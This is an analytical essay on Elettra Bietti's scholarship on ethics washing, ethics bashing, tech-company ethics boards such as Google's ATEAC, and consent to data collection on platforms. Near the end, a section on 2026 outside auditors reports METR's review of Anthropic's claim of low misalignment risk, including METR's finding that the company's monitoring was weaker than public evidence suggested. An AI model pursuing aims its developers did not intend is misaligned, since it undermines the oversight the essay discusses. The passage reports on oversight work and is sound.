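# Elettra Bietti on ethics washing, ethics bashing and the regulation of digital platforms

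## Elettra Bietti and the dispute over ethics in technology companies

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar at Northeastern University in Boston, studies digital platforms, which are online services such as Google Search or Facebook that connect users, sellers or advertisers and set the terms on which they deal. In 2020 she published a short conference paper about the word "ethics". She argued that technology companies were using the language and institutions of ethics to look responsible and avoid regulation without changing their conduct, a practice critics already called "ethics washing". She also coined the term "ethics bashing" for the critics' error of dismissing ethics and moral philosophy (reasoned inquiry into what is right, just or valuable) as if they were nothing more than the uses companies make of them. Her later articles cover consent to data collection, data itself, and antitrust,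 the law against monopolies and anticompetitive conduct.

### Career

Bietti began her career as a lawyer at Allen & Overy, where she worked in Brussels and London from 2012 to 2016 on competition (antitrust) law and intellectual property disputes. Her clients included technology and pharmaceutical companies. Her interest in technology began there, according to *Elettra Bietti*, her profile at Northeastern University's computing college. From 2017 to 2021 she was a legal adviser to Privacy International, a London campaign group.

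She began a doctorate at Harvard Law School in the same year and finished it in 2022, under the internet-law scholar Yochai Benkler and three other committee members. Her dissertation was titled *Law, Freedom and Power in the Digital Platform Economy*. Her defence of moral philosophy has older roots. Her CV, published by Northeastern University, lists a research job at University College London, where she worked on the third edition of Stephen Guest's book about Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin, a legal philosopher, held that nobody can interpret the law without making moral judgements, and this view reappears in her argument. She was also a fellow at Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics in 2018–19, shortly before she wrote the paper.

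Bietti joined Northeastern University in 2023 after a year of joint fellowships at New York University and Cornell Tech. She is now associate professor of law and computer science, and the university lists her fields as antitrust, contracts, law and technology, privacy and political economy. The last of these points to law and political economy, a school of legal thought which holds that law creates markets and distributes power within them. On that view, rules of property, contract and liability helped to make platforms what they are, so someone who holds it will not see a company's ethics code as filling a gap that law has not yet covered.

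### How companies took up ethics

In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), Ben Green, a postdoctoral scholar at the University of Michigan, describes how the dispute began. In 2016 ProPublica reporters found that an algorithm used in American criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a firm that built profiles of voters, had taken data from millions of Facebook users without their knowledge and used it to aim advertisements for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The same year, it emerged that Google was building software to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense. Many people in the industry and in universities attributed such harms to a lack of attention to ethics, and so saw more attention to it as the remedy.

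Technology companies wrote principles for AI. Of 36 prominent statements of such principles in one survey, two dated from 2014 and sixteen from 2018, and a wider survey in 2019 counted 84 sets of guidelines. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind and the police-equipment maker Axon set up ethics teams or advisory boards. Some firms hired ethicists, and others sold ethics advice as a service. Several of the largest founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops best practices and, by Bietti's account, depends entirely on industry money.

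Most of this was self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or industry writes and enforces for itself. A company can interpret its own rules narrowly or drop them. Microsoft promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would put democratic freedoms at risk, and then, as Green recounts, invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose technology supports military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Google withdrew from the drone project when its employees objected, issued AI principles, and a few years later was pursuing Defense Department contracts again. Principles such as "AI should be socially beneficial" were also so general that they gave critics little to hold companies to, and the boards had no authority to veto a project.

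### Google's nine-day council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC, became the standard example. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times in 2019 to consider hard cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

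Within a week one person had declined the invitation, Time reported. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). Counts of the signatures differ, probably because the list kept growing. Time reported hundreds, Common Dreams (2019) and MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* both gave nearly 2,500, and Bietti gives 2,556. On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's post saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it.

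Bietti's 2021 article dates the announcement to 26 May 2019, which cannot be right, since the council had ended by early April. The notes to the 2020 version have the same wrong month. The error doesn't affect her argument, but Google's own post is the better source to cite for the date.

The affair is less clear evidence of ethics washing than its fame suggests. The petitioners objected to James, and the council might well have survived without her. The AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, quoted in Common Dreams, welcomed the outcome as a defeat for "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, criticise the council's design instead, because its members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year and give advice that Google's research and development teams were free to ignore. That objection would have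 applied even if everybody had admired all eight members, and it is the one that matters for Bietti's argument. But the council closed at the start of the month in which its meetings were due to begin, so nobody found out whether Google would have ignored its advice.

### The earlier critics

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, thought that governments were as much to blame as companies. In his view, politicians who could not or would not regulate had turned to ethics as an easier option, so "ethics" had become the new name for industry self-regulation.

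Wagner gives an example of each kind. At one conference, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly insisted that the company behaved ethically. She blamed the British government for DeepMind's receiving the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. The second example is the European Commission's plan to draw up AI ethics guidelines "on the basis of" the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asks why the Commission did not simply call for applying it to digital technology. Turning it into guidelines makes binding rights merely potential. A person whose rights a company disregards cannot go to court, and the Commission will legislate only if enough companies misbehave in public. Green reports what happened next, relying on the account of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the Commission's expert group, which had four ethicists among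 its 52 members. Metzinger had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI applications must not cross, and the industry representatives had them removed.

Wagner did not conclude that ethics was worthless. Wagner proposes six minimum conditions for taking an ethics scheme seriously:

- early and regular participation by the people affected
- independent outside oversight
- openness about how and why decisions were made
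- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights
- a clear statement of what happens when the scheme and the law conflict

ATEAC is a fair test of the list. It included outsiders, but only as advisers with no power of oversight. Its planned report would have covered the council's discussions, not Google's reasons for its decisions, and Walker's announcement contains nothing about conflicts with the law. Wagner also warned that ethics itself suffers when governments and companies substitute it for regulation, and Bietti's paper continues that argument more than it opposes it.

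Paul Nemitz, an official in the European Commission's justice department, approached the question by looking at corporate power. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Nemitz (2018) lists four sources of power that Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had accumulated. They had enough money to fund lobbying and research and to buy promising start-ups. They controlled the channels through which citizens follow politics, while Google and Facebook took the advertising revenue that used to pay for newspapers. They held detailed profiles of individuals, and they led in turning AI research into usable services. Nemitz insists on considering the four together, because a company that dominates AI development can also shape the public debate on how to regulate it.

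Nemitz then turns to the companies' record. Google came into conflict with copyright law over its book-scanning project, and Uber with labour and transport law. Facebook paid a fine of 110 million euros for giving the Commission false information about its purchase of WhatsApp. Nemitz asks which AI problems society can leave to ethics "safely and with good conscience", and which need laws, meaning enforceable rules legitimated by a democratic process. His argument relies heavily on the companies' history, since if they treated binding rules as optional, there is little reason to expect them to follow voluntary ones. It does not follow that ethics and law are separate categories into which problems can be sorted, an assumption Bietti later disputed.

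In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied what people with "ethics" in their job titles do at work, which neither Wagner nor Nemitz did. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than a thousand employees and a large presence in California, and did fieldwork at industry meetings and elsewhere. They call most of these people "ethics owners", because in company jargon the "owner" of a project is the person responsible for carrying it through the organisation. One of them spent a fair part of her working hours criticising her own industry, and had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic clients.

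These ethics owners were not public relations staff, and the study does not describe them as cynics. They struggled because of what their employers rewarded. Engineers were promoted for launching products and for raising revenue or clicks, and when ethics owners met, they nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into the annual staff reviews. One interviewee made the business case that "ethics ... never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money." Another found ethics work easier where there was no regulation. Metcalf and colleagues argue that under such conditions "ethics" comes to mean whatever the company is not yet doing but is capable of doing. That includes a checklist, but usually not a decision to give up a profitable line of business. They warn that companies may settle open questions about human values too early, and that ethics may be absorbed into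 what the industry already believes about merit, technical fixes and markets.

Seventeen interviews with people who had taken on the cause of ethics cannot show how common this is, but they do suggest how it happens. That mechanism complicates the use of "ethics washing" as an accusation of bad faith, because an honest and hard-working ethics team could produce much the same result as a cynical one.

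### The working group and the two versions

Bietti knew this criticism firsthand. She belonged to the Ethical Tech Working Group, which Mary Gray and Kathy Pham had founded in 2017 at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Its members came from law, computer science, philosophy, divinity, art and other fields. At each weekly meeting, they took turns saying what was on their minds about ethics and technology. According to the editorial to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), the journal issue that came out of the group, members often asked what a word meant to the person who had just used it, because it meant something different to them. In her paper, Bietti likewise points out that people use the word "ethics" to mean different things.

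Bietti disagreed with some of the people in that room. Green wanted data scientists to embrace politics openly instead of ethics. Lily Hu, another regular, was suspicious of moral language that helps people avoid political fights. Bietti cites Green's article when she describes how critics wrongly draw the lines between ethics, justice and political action. She thanks Green, Hu and three of the four members of her doctoral committee for their comments.

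Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* exists in two versions with different subtitles. She wrote the first, "A View on Tech Ethics from Within Moral Philosophy" (2020), in December 2019 as a ten-page paper for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (then FAT*, now FAccT). The expanded eighteen-page article, "A Moral Philosophy View on Tech Ethics", appeared in the *Journal of Social Computing* in 2021.

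The second version opens with the ATEAC affair and a more recent event, Google's dismissal in December 2020 of Timnit Gebru, a leader of the company's AI ethics team who had co-written a paper on the harms of large language models. Bietti also slightly changed her charge against the critics. In the 2020 abstract she faults them for treating philosophy as an alternative to political representation and social organising. In 2021 she added law to the start of that list, and in the article itself she answers Nemitz by name.

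## The argument against ethics washing and ethics bashing, and its critics

Bietti illustrates what moral philosophy is for by asking what is wrong with surveillance. Her 2021 article, printed in *Technology Ethics in Action*, starts from the common feeling that surveillance is creepy and looks for reasons behind it. People censor themselves when they know someone is watching, and so develop less freely. Surveillance can also do harm, for instance when a company uses the data to discriminate. Watching people covertly, or watching some groups more than others, fails to respect them as equals.

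These reasons lead to different policies. Someone who cares most about self-development might accept data collection that brings people personalised job opportunities, if those opportunities are shared fairly. Someone who cares most about harm would try to reduce the discrimination. Someone who sees a denial of respect might want to ban surveillance or allow very little of it. Two campaigners could therefore sign the same petition and then disagree about the resulting bill. They would have discovered the disagreement earlier if they had worked through their reasons.

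Bietti compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their intuitions and considered judgements against each other until the two fit. The method doesn't determine which reason should take priority. Bietti says this remains a matter of commitment and deliberation. Her claim for philosophy is therefore modest, and the example supports it.

Bietti thinks such inquiry has two kinds of value. Its instrumental value lies in its results, such as a better law or, for a company, a better reputation. Its intrinsic value lies in the practice itself, above all for the people engaged in it. The two can go together, but she argues that the more people do ethics for the sake of something else, the less it is worth to society. On this view, companies and their harshest critics make the same mistake of treating ethics only as a means to an end.

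The paper's argument is weakest where it links worth to motive. If a company withdraws a dangerous product only to protect its reputation, its customers are just as safe as if it had acted on principle. The objection that such a company would put the product back on sale once nobody was looking is also about results, not motive. When Bietti discusses actual company programmes, she drops motives and relies on better grounds.

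### Three arguments against company programmes

Bietti first argues that these programmes do little good, because the company controls them. Apple forbade its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, to make public appearances. Microsoft's AI ethics board does not disclose the reasons for its decisions. Google dismissed Timnit Gebru and then her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell. In June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft soon made similar announcements. Bietti attributes these decisions to political pressure after George Floyd's death in Minneapolis, not to the companies' ethics staff.

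The IBM case is stronger evidence that outside pressure works than that internal ethics work fails, because IBM's ethics staff may already have had the case against the product ready when the protests came. The dismissals at Google are better evidence that internal work fails, since the company acted against its own ethicists. Axon's ethics board complicates Bietti's argument because it recognised, from inside a company, that facial recognition needed public oversight. But the board more or less agreed with her by asking for outsiders to take over the decision.

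The argument about intrinsic value concerns the scope of ethical inquiry. If a facial recognition system identifies white people more accurately than Black people, an ethics board may ask the engineers to correct the error. Bietti says the board must also be free to ask whether the police should have the system at all, even if it is accurate, and whether people should make these decisions instead. If the company rules those questions out, or the board ignores them, the board's inquiry loses most of its intrinsic value. This holds even if every member is sincere, so Bietti thinks it unhelpful to dwell on people's intentions. This is also consistent with what Metcalf and colleagues found in interviews with ethics staff who believed in their work.

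Her third argument would apply even to a programme that did some good. Facebook set up its Oversight Board, a court-like body of outside experts, to rule on disputed decisions about users' posts. The American constitution's protection of free speech makes it hard for the government to regulate such decisions, so many people welcomed the board as a restraint on the company. Bietti expects the board to serve Facebook more than users. It gives the company a defence against courts and legislators and directs attention to individual posts while Facebook keeps developing the News Feed algorithms that decide what people see. The public may come to regard a contested practice as settled, and poorly funded activists then have to prove otherwise. Bietti makes a related criticism of users' consent to data collection.

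This is the most original of the three arguments and the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without a board. It also applies to weak privacy laws, which can make bad conduct look acceptable too, yet few people would conclude that legislatures should stop passing privacy laws until they can pass strong ones.

Talking about ethics can also expose a company to criticism. Lily Hu, writing in the same journal issue, points out that a company that does so concedes that the public may judge it by ethical standards. Google's employees held the company to such standards when they pressed it to give up military contracts and its advisory council, ATEAC. Hu offers this as a reason for cautious hope rather than as a prediction.

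Bietti acknowledges exceptions to these arguments. She allows that some companies really try to keep their ethics work independent, and that self-regulation is welcome where a public agency would be ineffective and the company's own rules would improve matters.

### The case against the critics

Bietti also criticizes people who responded to ethics washing by deciding that ethics itself was the problem. At a conference in 2018, the human rights expert Philip Alston joked that he wanted to "strangle ethics". A year later, the contrast between narrow "ethics" and broad "justice" was a central topic at the conference where Bietti would publish her paper. She finds three fallacies in this reaction against ethics.

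One form of ethics bashing is to oppose ethics to justice. Bietti replies that an ethics that ignores structural inequality, capitalist extraction or the environment is empty, so justice is part of ethics rather than a rival to it. Another form is to equate ethics with self-interested politics, as if moral reasoning were just whatever happens on a company's ethics board. A critic who calls such a board a sham is making a moral judgement and has to be ready to defend it as one.

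Both replies depend on using "ethics" in Bietti's wide sense. Someone who rejects ethics in the narrow sense of a company's checklist can accept everything she says and still reject ethics in that sense. Bietti partly admits this when she attributes ethics bashing to a misunderstanding about language and to ignorance of moral philosophy or resistance to it.

The remaining fallacy is to oppose ethics to law. Bietti's example is Nemitz, who asked which problems of AI society could leave to ethics and which needed enforceable rules. She thinks his question rests on legal positivism, the view that what the law is and what it ought to be are separate matters. Dworkin denied this. On Bietti's reading, he held that law exists only through the moral and political commitments people express when they interpret and apply it. Lawyers therefore do moral philosophy even when they don't mean to, and the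 choice between law and ethics is a false one.

The appeal to Dworkin does not answer Nemitz's point about enforcement. Even if Dworkin was right that every judgment involves moral reasoning, a court can fine Facebook and an ethics board cannot. Nemitz's point depends only on that difference, which a follower of Dworkin can accept as easily as a positivist can. Bietti herself accepts it when she says that morality requires effective laws and robust external checks. O'Hara (2026) remarks in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that there is no legal demand to be ethical, and no theory of how judges interpret statutes will create one.

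Her reply does establish the narrower point that ethics covers more than the issues lawmakers decide not to legislate about. Nemitz wanted to know what society can leave to ethics "with good conscience", which is already a moral question. Lawmakers therefore have to do some ethics before they can decide what to legislate about.

Bietti's charge of ethics bashing is harder to sustain against Ben Green and Hu. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) argues that the dispute is about what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it, not whether being ethical is desirable. Green notes that people in technology use the word for moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. Green also calls moral philosophy "essential" to improving technology, but warns that philosophers who defend ethics may lend respectability to the superficial kind, and that critics who abandon the word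 to companies lose a tool they need. Bietti's charge has some basis in the article she cites, a different one in which Green recommends politics in place of ethics.

Hu compares technology ethics with human rights. In the 1980s the Reagan administration used the language of human rights to justify supporting El Salvador's military government, and Hu fears the language of ethics will be misused in a similar way. She also argues that companies and ethics institutes depend on each other. Companies need ethics to keep the public's goodwill, while the institutes need corporate failures to criticise and attention from companies to stay relevant. Even so, she thinks it is too early to give up on technology ethics, and wants people to reclaim the word "ethics" from those who are redefining it.

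Neither writer attacks moral philosophy, and Bietti names few people who do. A better example is the philosopher Mich Ciurria, writing after Bietti's papers appeared. In Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, Ciurria describes the history of professional philosophy as largely a history of "sell-outs" who used their skill in argument to defend the rich and powerful. Ciurria says AI companies hire ethicists to approve projects that the companies have no intention of changing, and criticizes the profession and its canon as well as the companies. Yet Ciurria also calls such work an abuse of philosophical expertise and a waste of talent, which makes sense only if the expertise has a proper use. Bietti could fairly cite this as proof that even a fierce critic is still doing moral philosophy, but that wouldn't answer Ciurria's complaint about who pays the philosophers.

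### What still divides them

If Bietti and the critics both reject company programmes, their remaining disagreement is partly over a word. They also disagree substantively about whether ethics can be independent anywhere. Bietti wants ethics work to move out of companies, with a wider mandate and most of its money from other sources. On Hu's account, that would not be enough, because institutes outside the companies also depend on the industry. Green reports that technology companies help fund FAccT, the conference where Bietti published the first version of her paper. Bietti asks for funding to be disclosed and discussed more openly, which would make this dependence more visible but would not remove it.

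Another objection is that philosophers made themselves easy to exploit. Much of their work offers general principles to an individual who wants to know what to do. A company can adopt the principles, interpret them to suit itself and carry on as before. Bietti concedes part of this. She cites criticism of the Moral Machine, an MIT experiment that turned the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people) into a game and used the many answers it collected to derive guidelines for self-driving cars. She wants more philosophy, done with closer attention to context, and prefers work like Helen Nissenbaum's on privacy, which spells out what an abstract norm means in a particular setting.

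Others think the remedy is politics. The technologist Robin Berjon coined "ethicswishing" for the belief that good intentions and technical skill are enough to build technology for social good. In *Ethicswishing*, Berjon quotes fine-sounding corporate statements about responsibility, then reveals that they came from the tobacco company Philip Morris. The essay's central idea is reserve control, the power that someone could use at any time but chooses not to. A company that adopts non-binding values keeps this power, and Berjon expects the company to use it sooner or later. Berjon therefore wants checks and balances, and suggests calling the field "tech politics". Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, also wants ethics to become political, but still calls it ethics. Tafani (2022), in *What’s wrong with “AI ethics” narratives*, rejects the companies' version of AI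 ethics as a distraction from legal regulation and holds that a genuinely moral discussion of AI is "necessarily political".

These writers extend Bietti's argument more than they answer it, since she too says that morality requires outside checks, but they correct her emphasis. She ends by asking for a slower and richer investigation of what companies owe to people, animals and the planet, which a company with reserve control can ignore. A new name is unlikely to help much. Hu observes that no choice of words guarantees that a movement will win, and companies can adopt the language of democracy as they did that of ethics.

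### How the term has travelled

Readers have downloaded Bietti's 2020 draft more than 3,000 times from SSRN, an online repository of research papers, but later writers have not always used "ethics bashing" in her sense. In *Economies of Virtue* (2022), Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues use it for a wave of criticism of ethics boards, ethics teams and industry-funded research, and they consider that criticism fair. They invited contributors to respond to the trend by examining who pays for AI ethics. Most of this criticism would not count as bashing in Bietti's sense, because it targets companies' use of ethics, not moral philosophy. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their own volume grew out of a workshop grant of 9,000 Australian dollars, and that they had noticed AI ethics was an easy subject to get funded.

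Frank and Klincewicz stay closer to Bietti in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, a chapter written in 2023. They quote her definition, call ethics bashing a backlash to be resisted, and propose resisting it by setting limits to the field. On their view, if an objection to predicting who will reoffend would apply equally to predictions from a Magic 8 Ball, it is an objection to predictive policing and not a matter for AI ethics. Such limits would make the field more clearly defined, but companies could still misuse it.

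The term "ethics washing" is older than "ethics bashing" and has spread further. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) says that most people now know the first term, and doesn't mention the second. Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, instead pairs ethics washing with "us-washing", in which people excuse themselves by blaming AI for faults they built into it. Like Bietti, Harcourt thinks that rejecting ethics washing is not enough, but is concerned that critics flatter themselves rather than that they dismiss philosophy.

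### Outside auditors in 2026

A recent case is a useful test of the three arguments against company programmes, though it came several years after Bietti's papers and the application is not hers. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement an accord that the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in *What's In A Name?*, describes as a set of voluntary commitments.

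The plan is better on control than ATEAC, which had neither a government deadline nor minimum standards to come. But the companies hire the auditors, who are to be in place before the standards are due, and a company that signed voluntarily keeps what Berjon calls reserve control.

There is some evidence of what an outside reviewer can do. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (roughly, the models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The evaluation group METR (October 2026) examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's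 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's review counts against a strong version of the argument about scope. METR answered a narrow question about one section of one company's report, and did not have to consider whether anybody should build such models. It still learned something outsiders could not have learned from the public evidence, and it published a judgement that was unwelcome to the company. Narrow scope does the damage Bietti describes when it excludes the most important question, as with the police and facial recognition. For the auditors, that question may be whether a company should release a model at all.

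Her argument about legitimacy is stronger. The headline "Outside reviewer agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate about METR's review but misleading, because the agreement depended on limits in the models' abilities that may not last. Readers would need METR's reasons to see this. If the new auditors can publish only a verdict, or if their clients choose which reasons to release, even an honest audit could reassure the public more than the evidence justifies.

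## Consent to data collection and the ideas that left platforms unregulated

In *Consent as a Free Pass*, Bietti (2020) criticises notice and consent, the practice of treating data collection as justified because the company showed users its terms and they clicked "I agree". Bietti thinks this click can make data collection look acceptable without changing it, much as an ethics board can for a company's conduct.

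Bietti begins with consent between people. An owner's invitation turns what would be trespassing into a visit, but even real consent doesn't always have this effect. In her example, a schoolboy called Bill lets John eat his snack. If they are friends, this is sharing. If Bill agrees because of a long history of bullying, he may still have been free to refuse that day, but his agreement doesn't make John's conduct acceptable. She uses the term "idealized consent" for treating the second case as if it were the first.

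Bietti sets three conditions for consent to justify anything. People must be able to give away the thing in question, their consent must not significantly harm third parties, and an objectionable imbalance of power must not shape their choice.

Bietti argues that people cannot give up certain protections, even by consent. She cites a 1995 French case which established that people with dwarfism could not agree, for money, to let a nightclub's customers throw them. She puts protection from covert manipulation in the same class, because someone who secretly alters the conditions in which another person acts is using that person as a tool. People can give up other kinds of privacy, as when they tell a doctor about an illness or invite a neighbour to dinner. But that consent is limited, so the dinner guest may not read the tax return lying on the table, and someone who posts a video on YouTube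 has not agreed to receive advertisements based on its content.

The Cambridge Analytica affair is the clearest example of the harm to third parties. About 300,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook, and through them the firm obtained about 87 million profiles, mostly those of their friends. A Facebook executive said afterwards that "everyone involved gave their consent", but the friends had only left a setting switched on. Even in ordinary use, what one person discloses helps a platform make predictions about other people with similar tastes.

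Users have little power because they cannot negotiate the terms, and their alternatives are often settings that the platform designed. Small inducements also sway users. Bietti cites an experiment by Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker in which people who said they cared about privacy handed over their friends' email addresses in return for pizza. She also draws on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argues that power is most effective when it shapes what people want, so that they never form a grievance.

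Bietti concludes that none of the three conditions is met on platforms, and that relying on consent there justifies nothing. She also thinks this reliance is harmful because it burdens users with decisions they cannot sensibly make, puts companies' profits ahead of users' basic rights, and makes direct limits on data collection look like an attack on freedom.

The point about third parties is the most secure of the three because it needs no theory of manipulation. The point about power may apply too widely, since hardly anyone can negotiate with a bank or an airline either, and few people would say that those contracts justify nothing. Bietti therefore has to rely on what platforms hide in their dealings with users, but she overreaches when she treats data privacy as "coextensive" with protection from manipulation based on personal data. A shoe advertisement that a user recognises as the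 result of last week's search may be annoying, but it is hard to call it covert.

### The German case against Facebook

This argument is harder to make against European law than against American law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and consent is only one of six grounds on which a company may process data. Bietti thinks the law still relies too much on individual control, a criticism she also made in a 2020 paper, *The Discourse of Control and Consent Over Data in EU Data Protection Law and Beyond*.

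In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ruled against Facebook for requiring users to let it combine their Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites. The authority found that Facebook had 95 per cent of the daily active users of social networks in Germany. It reasoned that people who had to agree or go without an account had not consented freely, so the processing broke the GDPR, and it treated this breach as an abuse of Facebook's dominant position. Facebook could keep combining the data only if users had a real option to refuse. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, called this an "internal divestiture" of Facebook's data.

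Bietti welcomed the attempt to use privacy law and competition law together, and the attention to the imbalance between Facebook and its users. Her main complaint was that the remedy did not fit the problem the authority had identified. The authority said Facebook had coerced its users, but it described the harm as a loss of control, which more choices could fix. She predicted that users would keep choosing "the least burdensome option" among those Facebook was willing to tolerate.

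Bietti's account stops in August 2019, when a court in Düsseldorf suspended the decision. The judges thought that users chose Facebook's terms for themselves and that nobody had proved harm to competitors. Bietti took this to confirm that a case built on consent is easy to attack. She also wrote that the court had overturned the decision, which was premature because the ruling was only interim. In June 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed that ruling. Its main objection to Facebook's terms was that they gave users no choice about how much of their data from elsewhere the company used.

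The Düsseldorf court referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which largely supported the authority on 4 July 2023. The court held that a competition authority may consider whether a dominant company has broken the GDPR, though it must cooperate with the privacy regulators. Dominance is an important factor in deciding whether consent is valid, but does not by itself make it invalid, and the company has to prove that consent was free. Users must be able to refuse data processing that the service does not need without losing the service altogether. The company may offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

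Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, used that last phrase when it began in November 2023 to offer Europeans a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying about €10 a month, or more on a phone, for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. Critics called this "pay or consent". The European Data Protection Board, a body of national privacy regulators, advised in April 2024 that large platforms would in most cases not obtain valid consent by offering only those two options. In November 2024 Meta cut the price and added a free version in which advertisements were less personalised. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a newer law for the largest platforms, for the earlier arrangement. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer users a new choice between sharing all their data and sharing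 less.

Bietti's prediction was a good one, because consenting was the least burdensome option for anybody who did not want to spend €10 a month. The fee also fits her warning that markets in data lead people who are short of money to give up privacy that others keep. But her claim of consent's "irrelevance to data governance" now looks too strong, since rules about consent eventually produced a free version that relies on less personal data. This took more than five years, and it happened because regulators and courts went beyond the wording of the agreement and judged which options a dominant company had to offer.

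### Paternalism, notices and weak consent

Bietti uses a test from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon to answer the objection that a law treats people as children if it stops them from trading their data for a service they like. Limiting a choice for people's own good is likely to seem justified if they risk a very serious loss, if having the choice does little to protect them, if losing it does little to limit how they express themselves, and if choosing badly is so common that the law doesn't mark out any group as inferior. She thinks limits on trading personal data pass this test. Most people click without reading, and few would say that accepting a privacy policy expresses who they are.

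The difficulty is showing that the loss is serious. Scanlon adds that the objection to paternalism is strongest where people disagree about how serious the loss is, and Bietti reports "serious disagreement" over whether people lose any core freedom or well-being by trading away their data. Someone who has used Facebook for ten years and noticed nothing worse than advertisements will not be persuaded that they do. Bietti's own argument about third parties is a better answer. A rule that stops a quiz from collecting the data of a user's friends isn't paternalistic, because it protects the friends.

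The philosopher Daniel Susser accepts most of the case against consent but wants to keep the notices. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019), he points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, listed notice and choice as separate principles in 2000. Critics have mostly shown that choice fails. A grandmother who must accept a social network's terms or miss the pictures of her grandchildren has no real choice, but it doesn't follow that the network should be free to hide its practices. Susser also argues that strict privacy laws seemed unlikely to pass in the US, so it would be imprudent to give up an existing tool for a better one that might never arrive.

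Bietti replies that this is a reason to combine notices with stronger protections, not a defence of the present system. Susser, who has also called for more substantive regulation, would agree. They still disagree about whether notices do any good in the meantime. Bietti cites the legal scholar Julie Cohen's observation that disclosure rules gave companies a reason to track people by less visible means. But one of Bietti's own examples favours Susser, because a regulator can hold a company to its privacy policy even if almost nobody reads it. The FTC could act against Facebook over changes to its privacy settings partly because Facebook had told users they could restrict access to information when they could not.

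Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, also keeps a weak form of consent. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he agrees that consent to data collection is largely a fiction and that the law cannot make it real. He wants the law to treat it as "murky", between consent and no consent, so that clicking "agree" gives a company only limited permission that regulators can easily revoke. The company would also have duties that users could not waive by clicking, including duties to be loyal to them and to avoid unreasonable risks.

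Under Solove's scheme, the duties provide most of the protection, so Bietti could reasonably ask what purpose clicking to consent still serves. One answer is that it lets people who object to a service stay out of it, which has some value even if most people never use it that way. Bietti comes close to this position when she writes that notice and consent, if it is here to stay, needs strict privacy standards alongside it.

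### Three early views of the internet

According to Bietti, regulators kept returning to consent long after researchers had shown its faults. In *A Genealogy of Digital Platform Regulation*, Bietti (2023) looks for an explanation in the history of ideas. She distinguishes three views of internet freedom from the 1990s and argues that they shaped three current approaches to platforms.

The anarcho-libertarians saw the internet as a place of free social life where the state should not interfere. In *Self-Regulating Platforms and Antitrust Justice*, Bietti cites two of their best-known texts, both from 1996. John Perry Barlow declared the independence of cyberspace, and David Johnson and David Post proposed that the law recognise a border between cyberspace and the "real world". Bietti finds their successors among people who are averse to any regulation of platforms.

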